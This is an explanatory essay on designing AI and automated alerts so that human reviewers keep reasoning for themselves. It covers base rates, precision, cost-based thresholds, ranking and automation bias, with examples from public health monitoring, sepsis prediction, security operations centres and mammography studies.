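# Presenting AI alerts so that people still reason for themselves

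## What an alert does and how it can mislead its reader

An alert is a message from an automated system that a case may need a person's attention. Hospitals use alerts to identify patients who are getting worse, banks use them to find suspicious payments, and public health agencies use them to detect unusual rises in reported infections. The person who receives the alert decides what it means and what to do about it. Organisations divide the work this way because nobody can watch everything, and because a system that uses only a small part of the facts is sometimes wrong. The arrangement fails when the person follows a wrong alert, ignores a right one, or stops looking at cases without alerts.

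### One alert, from data to action

A hypothetical analyst at a regional public health agency studied epidemiology and knows little about machine learning. Every morning the agency receives new figures for 1,000 daily data series. Each series is a count for one place, such as hospital admissions for respiratory illness in one county or positive salmonella tests in another. She cannot study 1,000 graphs every morning, so software checks the figures and sends her alerts.

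One Tuesday, a county the analyst rarely thinks about reports 66 respiratory admissions. The software has calculated from recent weeks that the county normally has about 40 on a Tuesday, with a standard deviation (the usual size of the ups and downs) of 8. It gives the day a score of (66 − 40) / 8 = 3.25, which measures only how far admissions are from the expected number. The agency has set the alert threshold at 3, and the system raises an alert for any score at or above it. The analyst therefore sees a message that respiratory admissions are unusually high, with the county and the date.

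The message contains neither the 66 nor the 40 unless the designer chose to include them, and nothing in it shows that the score only just passed the threshold. A score of 2.9 would have produced no message.

The analyst now has to judge why admissions rose. More people may be ill, or the hospital may have begun on Monday to count patients under overnight observation as admissions. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem, in which an algorithm can flag a sharp rise in hospitalisations as an outbreak while a person may know of a new policy on how hospitals record them. The score is 3.25 under either explanation, so the analyst has to check neighbouring counties, look at laboratory tests, or make phone calls. She may then warn the county's health officer, mark the figure as a recording change, or wait a day for more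 data.

Her workload is modest by real standards. Joshi and colleagues belong to Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University whose system monitors up to 5 million data points a day. The officials, modellers and journalists who depend on Delphi's data would not accept a fully automatic process, partly because human reviewers supply this sort of context and partly because of liability. (The account comes from the people who built the system, and only three reviewers did the daily monitoring, so it is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it does.)

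### Four outcomes

The agency has to decide what counts as a real problem before anyone can say how often the alerts are right. For the analyst, a real problem is a rise in illness that calls for a public health response. If only the hospital's forms had changed, Tuesday's alert would be a false alarm. An organisation that also checks the quality of its data, as Delphi does, could count the same alert as correct.

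Once the agency has settled the definition, each series on each day falls into one of four boxes.

| | Real problem | No real problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No alert** | Miss | Correct silence |

Four rates follow from counting the boxes:

- Sensitivity is the share of real problems that trigger an alert: hits / (hits + misses).
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alert: false alarms / (false alarms + correct silences).
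- The base rate is the share of all monitored cases that are real problems: (hits + misses) / all cases.
- Precision is the share of alerts that point to a real problem: hits / (hits + false alarms).

People easily confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of alerts that are false. The false-alarm rate is the share of all harmless cases that trigger an alert, and the analyst never sees most of those cases. The share of alerts that are false, which she does encounter in her work, also depends on the base rate, which is how common real problems are. When they are rare, most alerts can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low.

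The bottom row of the table poses another problem, because an analyst may not discover a miss until weeks later, if ever. She usually discovers a false alarm within a day or two, after making some calls. Her impression of the system therefore comes mostly from the top row, and she can come to rely on silence, assuming that nothing is wrong when no alert appears. Joshi and colleagues report that Delphi's reviewers had the opposite worry. On a day with few interesting alerts, the reviewers could not tell whether public health was calm or someone had set the thresholds badly.

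### The operator who is left to watch

Engineers and psychologists met these difficulties long before public health agencies did. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is an early and influential paper on process control, the running of plants such as power stations. Bainbridge observed that when designers automate a plant to remove the unreliable human operator, the operator is still left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator has to watch that the automatic system is working and take over when it is not.

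Taking over from an automated system is hard because the operator has stopped practising. Physical skills fade without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust a control and when. Knowledge of the plant fades too, since people recall best what they use often, and they learn which strategies work only by trying them and seeing the result. The operator also lacks a feel for what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel. Operators also tend to have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which demands more skill than ordinary running.

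Bainbridge thought it close to impossible for a person to keep watch over an automated system. Experiments on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, and the paper's most useful question is probably who notices when the alarm system is not working properly. Operators do not closely check a system that has run acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log does not fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also have no obvious basis for judging which of a computer's decisions to accept if the company installed it because it makes better decisions than they do.

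Only some of this applies to the analyst. She has no controls to steady, and she has hours where a plant operator may have seconds. Bainbridge allowed that people who work without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. But the points about knowledge and watching do seem to apply. If the analyst opens only the series that trigger alerts, she slowly loses her sense of what is normal in the others, which she needs both to doubt an alert and to notice when one is missing. The loss may take years to show. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

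Bainbridge wanted designers to keep alarms because nobody could find the right spot in a large plant quickly without them. Operators who deal with frequent alarms also get regular practice at thinking about the process, so the systems that seldom need a person may demand the most training. The argument rests on examples and other people's studies, so it can show where trouble is likely but not how large it is.

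### Following too readily and dismissing too readily

Many of the experiments come from aviation, as does the term automation bias, which means giving an automated output more weight than it deserves compared with other available information. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on several years of work with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds.

A commission error occurs when someone acts on a wrong alert despite other evidence against it. The analyst would commit one if she warned the county of an outbreak when the laboratory results, one click away, showed no rise in any respiratory virus. She may never have opened the results, or she may have opened them, seen the conflict, and decided that the software must be right. Skitka designed a set of scenario studies to separate these explanations. The difference matters for alert design because putting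 the laboratory results on the same screen may help in the first case but do little in the second.

An omission error occurs when someone misses a problem because no alert pointed to it. People also overlook problems without software, so Skitka compared students on a simplified flight simulator, some with an automated aid and some without. The aid announced most events but not all, and the students without it watched the instruments themselves. The students with the aid handled more events correctly overall. But they missed more of the unannounced events than the other students did, so the lack of an alert led them to miss events they would otherwise have seen.

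Neither term covers every bad result. If the analyst checks the laboratory, the neighbouring counties and the hospital, finds nothing against the alert and acts on it, she has made no commission error even if the alert turns out to be false, because she weighed the evidence she had. Automation bias is a fault in how a person weighs evidence, and one can detect it only where some contrary evidence was available.

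*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system, in experts as well as novices. It arose when manual tasks competed with the automated one for a person's attention, and simple practice did not overcome it. The analyst works under similar conditions, with meetings to attend and reports to write as well as alerts to read.

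Readers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss correct alerts. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called relying too much on automation "misuse" and neglecting it "disuse". They identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and traced many of them to designers who had balanced false alarms against misses without considering the base rate. Like Bainbridge, they also objected to what they called "abuse", in which designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product.

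Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each failure. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Delphi's reviewers behaved more like the mill operators. Faced with thousands of alerts a day, they stopped using them and went back to inspecting data by hand, guided by intuition and by what they had heard on the news. Ignoring a source that is nearly always wrong is sensible, but it means missing the few times the source is right.

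The goal is instead appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. This differs from moderate trust. An analyst who accepts half of her alerts at random trusts the system moderately, but she relies on it badly because she is as likely to accept a wrong alert as a right one.

### Which part of the work the software takes over

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently carrying out a function that a human formerly carried out. An alert fits this definition because someone once had to look through the graphs. But the definition doesn't specify which function, and software can take over some parts of an analyst's work and leave the rest.

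Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a framework for choosing what to automate and how much. It separates four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying out the choice. Designers can automate each stage to a greater or lesser extent, independently of the others. Parasuraman and his colleagues cared about what gets automated because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

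At the analyst's agency, software automates the first stage by collecting the 1,000 series each night, and the second by computing the score of 3.25. If the message only marks the county as worth a look, it is an attention signal, and the analyst still chooses the response. If the message reads "advise county hospitals to test for influenza", it is an action signal, and the software has moved into the third stage. A system that sent that advice to the hospitals by itself would also take over the fourth, and the analyst, like Bainbridge's operator, would be watching a machine act.

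The second and third stages are less distinct than the scheme suggests. An attention signal contains no recommendation, but whoever set the threshold has already chosen which series the analyst will look at and, in practice, which she will not. The aid in Skitka's simulator both announced events and recommended a response, so the commission errors seen there came from action signals. People may not follow a bare attention signal as readily.

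### What it would look like to support the analyst's reasoning

Agencies and vendors often promise that software will support human judgement and leave people in charge. That promise can be restated as claims that an observer could check.

When the alert about respiratory admissions arrives, the analyst should examine other evidence before she decides, by opening the laboratory results or calling the hospital. Software can record which pages she opened, but a person can open a page without taking it in. Bainbridge made a similar point about operators and their logs.

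The analyst should also be able to reject a wrong alert, which can be tested only on false alarms. When an alert is correct, a careful analyst and one who approves everything will both accept it, so a high rate of agreement between person and software is weak evidence of careful judgment. An analyst who rejected every alert would never commit a commission error but would be useless in an outbreak. The analyst's decisions have to depend on whether the alert is right. For that, she needs easy access to the underlying figures and a manager who will accept "I checked, and it was the forms" as an answer.

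Finally, she should still notice problems that no alert pointed to. This is the hardest check to make, because an observer needs to know of a real problem that the software missed. Being willing to look is also not enough. Joshi and colleagues report that Delphi's reviewers, who looked for themselves after giving up on the alerts, missed important events, especially in smaller regions and among the indicators that the interface did not display first. The analyst's quiet county is one such region, and if she looks at it only after an alert, she won't know whether 40 admissions is normal for a Tuesday there.

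## Setting the threshold: how many alerts to raise

The analyst can judge an alert better if she knows roughly how often alerts are right. That depends on the base rate and on where the agency sets the threshold. A lower threshold raises both the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, so to catch more problems, the agency must also send her more false alerts.

### How often an alert is right

Suppose that 10 of the analyst's 1,000 series contain a real problem on a given day, a base rate of 1%. The software has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. On average, it raises 9 alerts for the 10 real problems and 49.5 for the 990 harmless series. Of the 58.5 alerts she receives, 9 point to a real problem, so precision is about 15%.

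(If daily counts followed a bell curve, a threshold of 3 would produce a false alarm on only about one harmless day in 740. Real counts jump with holidays, backlogs and new forms, so an agency has to measure its false-alarm rate.)

Bayes' rule gives precision for any combination of rates. Call the base rate b, the sensitivity s and the false-alarm rate f. Real problems with an alert make up b × s of all cases, and harmless cases with an alert make up (1 − b) × f. Precision is the first group's share of the two together:

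precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

The same rule is easier to follow in odds. Before any alert, the odds that a series contains a real problem are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. An alert multiplies those odds by s / f, which here is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, so they become 18 to 99. An alert is strong evidence of a real problem, but real problems are so rare that the alert is still more likely to be a false alarm.

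The table keeps the software the same and changes only the base rate.

| Real problems per 1,000 cases | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 360 | 30 | 92% |
| 10 | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.9 | about 50 | 1.8% |

When the base rate falls tenfold, from 10 problems to 1, the analyst still gets about 51 alerts a day instead of 58.5. Her list looks much the same, but only one alert in 56 is now real. To restore precision to 15%, the agency would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.5% without losing any sensitivity.

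The top row shows how a system can look excellent in testing. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) warns that research test data typically contain far too many real attacks, and cites one set that is 40% attacks. A developer could truthfully report 92% precision on such data, but the agency that bought the software would get 15%. Stefan Axelsson did the same arithmetic for computer intrusions. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how security teams edit their detection rules, treats the later research on alert overload as a response to his result.

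### What a false alarm costs and what a catch is worth

A threshold with low precision can still be the right one. If missing an outbreak would do great harm and checking an alert takes 20 minutes, the analyst may be right to accept many false alarms.

Let c be the cost of a false alarm and V the benefit of catching a real problem, after paying for the check. If the probability that a series contains a real problem is p, an alert brings an expected benefit of p × V and an expected cost of (1 − p) × c. The software should raise the alert when the benefit is larger:

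p × V > (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to p > c / (c + V)

Suppose a false alarm wastes one check and catching a real problem is worth 30 checks. The software should then raise an alert whenever the probability of a real problem exceeds 1/31, or 3.2%. If a catch is worth only 10 checks, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use the same rule and the same 10-to-1 ratio for security alerts, and contrast it with the common default of 50%, which is correct only if a missed problem and a false alarm are equally bad.

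The rule needs a probability, and the analyst's score of 3.25 isn't one. The agency could estimate it by checking what share of past days with scores near 3.25 turned out to have real problems. Chowdhury and Tanvir make a similar correction, called calibration, before applying their threshold. They report that thresholds based on costs greatly reduce losses, but they tested this in a simulation without analysts. For comparison, they assumed that people who saw uncorrected scores would act only at 70% or higher, so the result is weak evidence of what real analysts would do.

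When comparing two thresholds, the rule applies to the precision of the extra alerts that the looser one adds. It is easy to use the average precision of all alerts by mistake. Suppose a stricter setting would give the agency a sensitivity of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, which means 6 true and 9.9 false alerts. Moving to the looser setting adds 42.6 alerts, of which 3 are real, or 7%. If a catch is worth 30 checks, the extra alerts are worth having. If it is worth 10, they are not, because 7% is below the required 9.1%, even though the looser setting's average precision is 15%.

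Putting a number on V is the hard part in practice. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the damage from a missed attack as unbounded, while a false alarm only takes up an analyst's time. Taken literally, an unbounded V would put the threshold at zero and the software would raise an alert for everything, which can't be right. The mistake is to assume that the analyst's time matters little however much of it the alerts use.

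### Why false alarms cost more as they pile up

Suppose the analyst has time for 20 checks a day. If she gets five alerts a day, checking a false alarm takes 20 minutes she would have used for a report. At 58.5 alerts a day, she can't check them all, so checking a false alarm means leaving another alert unchecked.

That other alert has a 15% chance of being real. If a catch is worth 30 checks, skipping it loses the value of about 4.6 checks, so c rises from 1 to 4.6 and the threshold probability rises from 3.2% to 13%. The extra alerts from the looser setting, of which 7% are real, were worth having when she had time for all of them but no longer are.

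The stricter setting also helps her find about twice as many real problems, even though it makes the software less sensitive. With the looser setting, she checks 20 of 58.5 alerts and, if she picks them at random, finds about 3 of the 10 real problems. With the stricter setting, she checks all 15.9 alerts and finds 6. Ndichu and colleagues suggest measuring the share of alerts that nobody makes a decision on, which they call the uninvestigated rate. In this example, the stricter setting reduces that rate from 66% to zero.

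An agency therefore has to set c and the threshold together, because the cost of a false alarm depends on how many alerts the threshold lets through. That cost also depends on staffing, so a threshold that works in March may be wrong in August, when half the team is on leave. Frequent false alarms may also change how people respond to later alerts, which would raise c further.

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused its alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses had reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the model may have become less accurate on a new kind of patient, or that the alerts may have been accurate but disruptive because the hospital was short of staff. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first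 wave needed intensive care or died, so many alerts could have been correct.

### The analyst as a second detector

The calculation so far leaves out the analyst, who checks the alert before the agency acts. Sorkin and Woods analysed this arrangement in 1985, treating the system and the person as two detectors in series.

Suppose the analyst has time to check every alert, and confirms 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. She confirms 7.2 of the 9 true alerts and 9.9 of the 49.5 false ones. The agency therefore finds 7.2 of the 10 real problems, but also takes 9.9 false actions, such as warning a county about an outbreak that isn't happening. Of its 17.1 actions, 42% are right, whereas 15% of the alerts were true.

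The drawback is lower sensitivity, 72% instead of 90%. An analyst who checks only the software's alerts can remove alerts but not add any, so the two together can never find more problems than the software alone. The analyst can find problems the software missed only by also looking at series without alerts.

These figures depend on an independence assumption only if the agency takes the 80% and 20% from somewhere else, such as a training exercise with randomly chosen series, or changes the threshold and expects the rates to stay the same. It then has to assume that, among real problems, the analyst is equally likely to confirm those the software flags and those it misses, and that the same holds among harmless cases. If the agency measured the rates on its own alerts at the present threshold, the calculation doesn't need this assumption.

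That will often be false. A new admissions form produces a jump that the software flags as an outbreak, and an analyst looking at the same graph sees an outbreak too. If she confirms 40% of false alerts because they look like real outbreaks, false actions double to 19.8 and only 27% of actions are right. Laboratory results help much more than a second look at the same graph because the software did not use them, so whatever caused the false alert is less likely to mislead her.

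An agency needs the analyst's separate rates for true and false alarms to make this calculation, and published studies do not always give them. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) reports that 12 employees judging real alarms from their own security centre were right in 83% of cases, but seldom gave a correct justification. The 83% combines true and false alarms, so it could come from someone who confirms most true alarms or someone who rejects nearly everything.

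### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, built the sepsis model that Michigan paused, and hundreds of US hospitals use it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the first version on 38,455 hospitalisations in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis.

With a threshold score of 6, *External Validation* counted alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations. The model caught 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, and its precision was 12%. The analyst's precision is similar, at 15%, but her software is good and its precision is low because the problems it looks for are rare. Sepsis was seven times as common as those problems, but the model was weak. With a sensitivity of 33% and a false-alarm rate of 17%, an alert only about doubled the odds of sepsis.

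Even the count of 843 correct alerts overstates the benefit, because all but 183 of those patients received timely antibiotics. If clinicians would have treated the others just as quickly without the model, V applies only to the 183, and staff had to deal with about 38 alerted hospitalisations for each of them.

Epic disputed the study, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Part of the disagreement was over what counts as sepsis. In Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021), Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, was too imprecise to be clinically useful.

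Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, its precision was between 13% and 26%. The first version's precision was 7% to 14% at the same sensitivity, so the new one is clearly better.

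The score that gave 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could end up with far too many alerts or far too few. Precision also depended on how common sepsis was. MetroHealth in Cleveland had a false-alarm rate of 4% and a precision of 20%. Oregon Health & Science University had three times the false-alarm rate but a higher precision, 26%, because sepsis was more than three times as common among its patients.

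These figures count each patient once. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so a nurse who responds to every high score has more alerts to handle. When every high score is counted, the new version produced 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that followed within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found a similar gap at another site, with a precision of 14.5% per patient and about 4% per prediction. In the four-system study, silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of those that remained were still false.

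The 2026 results may somewhat overstate how well the new version performs. The researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. Epic has told its critics that most studies tested its first-generation models, the journalist Anuja Vaidya reports. That is fair, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

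### Alert loads in security operations centres

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Estimates of how many alerts these teams receive vary widely. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) gives about 100 a day for the median organisation and nearly 1,000 for the largest, but also cites reports of well over 10,000. Part of the difference is probably due to whether alerts are counted before or after filtering. The centre in *SherAgent* (2026) gets thousands of raw alerts a day, and hundreds still need investigation after software removes duplicates and low-priority alerts.

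The most detailed count comes from Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, who analysed 115 million alerts from a supercomputing centre in Illinois. Its nine-person security team faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% had any connection with a successful attack. Even that overstates how many attacks there were, because a single attack can trigger a thousand alerts. The team recorded 11 successful attacks in the four years, and the network alerts could not have detected 4 of them. (From 2020 the centre blocked some suspicious traffic automatically, so people did not have to handle every alert.)

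In most of the other alerts, the software had detected something real. Yang and colleagues attribute at least 27% to attacks that failed and 49% to "benign triggers", in which the software correctly spotted what its rule described but the organisation had a legitimate reason for it. In an earlier survey, reported in *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), 14 of 20 practitioners agreed that their tools often produced false positives. In separate interviews at seven centres, analysts attributed most false positives to benign triggers, such as an outdated version of Java that the company keeps because an old system needs it.

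The analyst's hospital with the new form is also a benign trigger. Admissions really jumped, so a more accurate count would not have prevented the alert. Security teams often handle a recurring benign trigger by narrowing the rule to exclude it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* points out that this changes the rule permanently, whereas sorting alerts leaves it unchanged. A narrowed rule may later miss a real attack that resembles the harmless activity, leaving no alert for anyone to question.

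Software can also sort or group alerts before anyone reads them. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of such methods. One system, DeepCASE, reportedly cut analysts' workload by about 90% by letting them judge groups of similar events together. But only a small minority of the 87 studies tested their methods in working security centres. Most used public test data, which has the base-rate problem already described.

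### Ranking instead of a fixed threshold

If the analyst can check 20 series a day, the agency could show her the 20 most suspicious. Delphi moved toward this approach after trying threshold alerts.

Its first attempt worked much like the analyst's software, scoring each figure by how far it lay from its recent average, and produced tens of thousands of alerts a day. Joshi and colleagues tried grouping the alerts, usually by indicator, but this hid important data because nobody could tell in advance which grouping would matter. The thresholds also needed constant adjustment as reporting practices and volumes changed, which people could not do by hand for millions of series. When the team tuned alerts to match reviewers' expectations, the system mostly found the kinds of anomaly reviewers already knew about.

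A threshold also discards information about how unusual each figure is. A barely unusual figure and an extraordinary one both become alerts once they pass it. Delphi had no standard way to decide which of its thousands of alerts deserved attention first.

Users of the new system first describe what the data should look like. The system then scores each new figure by how far it departs from that expectation, on a scale that allows comparison between series. This lets it sort scores from a large city and a small county into one list, even though their counts are very different. Reviewers start at the top of the list and stop when the remaining entries no longer seem worth their time.

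Reviewers can open an entry to see a map and a graph, and add the figures for neighbouring counties, the state or the nation. They record the event's type and severity. Delphi later added simple filters, a map and a panel showing where high scores cluster, and a strip showing how a series' scores changed as its data were revised.

Ranking fits the earlier arithmetic well, because the cut-off moves with the reviewer's capacity and the weakest candidates drop off first. But someone still has to decide where to stop. A list of 20 may contain nothing worth a call on a calm day, and on a bad day it may leave out an outbreak ranked 21st. Reviewers therefore need to see how unusual the entries are as well as their order. Delphi did not require its reviewers to spend a set amount of time on the system, so how far down the list they read depended on their interest and their trust in it.

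In a three-month evaluation, reviewers using the new system logged up to 49 events in a session, compared with one or two before, and recorded events 54 times as fast. They also recorded larger patterns, which they had not done with the old system, such as repeated rises in respiratory illness across several counties in Puerto Rico.

The 54-fold gain, however, is measured against searching through graphs by hand, because Delphi's reviewers had already given up on the alerts. It therefore doesn't show how ranking compares with threshold alerts. Joshi and colleagues also found the finished system about five times as fast as a bare ranked list (their conclusion says six). Both versions used ranking, so that gain came from the filters, the context and the recording tools, or from practice, since Delphi introduced the changes one after another with the same small team. Nobody tested ranking against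 a well-set threshold with the same screens and reviewers. The evaluation also counted the events that reviewers recorded, without an independent list of the ones they missed.

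## Following wrong alerts and ignoring right ones

The agency's choice of threshold determines how often the software raises false alerts and how often it misses something it should flag. The analyst has to decide what to do when an alert appears and what to do about the many series without one. The software's errors affect these two decisions differently.

### Compliance and reliance on silence

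In papers published in 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warning systems, distinguished compliance from reliance on silence. Compliance means acting when an alert appears, and reliance on silence means assuming nothing is wrong when no alert appears. An analyst who investigates every alert and also reads through the series without alerts complies fully but doesn't rely on silence. A colleague who ignores most alerts and never opens a series without one rarely complies but relies fully on silence.

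False alarms should mainly weaken the analyst's compliance with alerts, because she learns from them that an alert may not be worth acting on. Misses should mainly weaken her reliance on silence, but only if she hears of them later, since the software gives no alert when they happen.

The arithmetic is less clear-cut. The table starts with the analyst's software, with 10 real problems among 1,000 series, and shows two ways the software could perform worse.

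| Software | Precision | Real problems among series without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 90%, false-alarm rate 5% | 15% | 0.11% |
| False-alarm rate doubled to 10% | 8.3% | 0.11% |
| Sensitivity halved to 45% | 8.3% | 0.58% |

Doubling the false-alarm rate barely changes the risk that there is a problem when no alert appears. Halving the sensitivity makes that risk about five times as high, and it also lowers precision, because the analyst gets fewer true alerts and just as many false ones. If she adjusted perfectly to these statistics, misses would weaken both her compliance with alerts and her reliance on silence, while false alarms would weaken only her compliance.

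Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found the reverse in 2007. Students did a tracking task while an imperfect automated aid helped them monitor a system. An aid that often missed problems seemed to reduce only their reliance on silence. An aid that often gave false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance on silence, and it hurt their overall performance more. A likely reason is that people notice false alarms easily and conclude that the whole system is poor.

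If the analyst reacted the same way, a run of false alarms would send her back to looking through graphs herself, as happened with Delphi's reviewers. She might catch some of the software's misses, but she would lose the time the software was supposed to save.

### Responding as often as the alarm is right

People also tend to match their response rate to an alarm's reliability, which psychologists call probability matching. James Bliss and his colleagues showed this in laboratory experiments in the 1990s. When half of the alarms were genuine, most participants responded to about half of all alarms.

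Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are genuine is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose that 75% of alarms are genuine and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Someone who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

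The loss is larger when most alerts are false but catching a real problem is valuable. If alerts had a precision of 15%, an analyst who matched her response rate to that precision would respond to 15% of them. If she picked them at random, she would respond to about 1.4 of the 9 real problems the software had found, and the sensitivity of the software and analyst together would fall from 90% to about 14%.

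A low response rate isn't always a sign of matching, however. An analyst who responds to 15% of her alerts could be choosing exactly the right ones. To tell the difference, an agency has to record which alerts she answers as well as how many.

### When a usually reliable aid is wrong

Over-reliance is harder to see in daily work, because an analyst who follows a good system is usually right, so researchers plant errors in the system's output. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) reported the experiment that much of the later research builds on.

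Eighty students flew the simplified simulator introduced earlier, half of them with the automated aid. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, which needed nearly constant attention. They also had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or when the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. The researchers told the students with the aid that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

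According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, which contradicted the gauges or map. That figure has no comparison group because the other students received no instructions.

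Skitka's report to NASA gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment. Of 100 events, the aid left 6 unannounced and gave wrong instructions on 6. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six. Yet students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. At those rates, their advantage would have disappeared if the aid had failed on about 20 events in 100. (This assumes that they would have gone on following a worse aid just as readily.)

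The students made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy. They thought it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94% both for announcing events and for giving correct instructions. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. In a follow-up with 144 students, neither adding a second crew member nor adding the word "Verify" to each instruction reduced either kind of error.

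Students in an unfamiliar simulator may not behave like professionals in their own field. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

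| Radiologists | Correct rating after a correct suggestion | Correct rating after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still far less often than with correct suggestions.

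A simulated system lets researchers decide which suggestions are wrong, so they can collect many errors from a few busy radiologists. A good real system might produce only a handful in the same time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead even experts.

The experiment is much weaker evidence of how often this happens in a clinic. The opening run of correct suggestions resembles a hospital's early experience with a good system, and it gives readers a reason to trust later suggestions. But the 30% error rate that follows is high, and radiologists who later learned the true diagnoses might stop trusting such a system. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the errors real software makes. And because every image came with a suggestion, the gap between the two columns combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones.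 In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) classes evidence from simulated reading experiments as a signal that needs further testing.

A small study from July 2026 avoided some of these problems by using a commercial AI system and the mistakes it actually made. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes how 10 readers examined mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The readers relied heavily on the AI when it marked nothing, and their median sensitivity for cancers it had missed fell from 71% to 39%. But they didn't follow its false alarms. When it wrongly marked something on a healthy patient's images, they correctly cleared 39% of these patients, up from 21% without AI.

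The display may partly explain this difference. The system marked every region that scored at least 10 out of 100, so a mark with a low score could have reassured the readers. Eye-tracking also showed that they looked slightly less thoroughly at the cancers the AI had missed, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That change seems too small to explain the whole fall in sensitivity, so some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it. The test contained 14 missed cancers among only 60 cases, so it can't show how many cancers a screening programme would miss this way.

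### Experts who keep to their own judgement

Other professionals have hardly deferred to the software. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists judged whether skin lesions in 24 images were benign or malignant. They first answered on a sliding scale without help, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The researchers told them that the AI was right about 80% of the time, and made it wrong on 5 of the 24 images.

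The AI's advice barely changed the dermatologists' accuracy. They were right in about 64% of cases before seeing it and 65% afterwards. If they had copied the AI every time, they would have been right in 79%.

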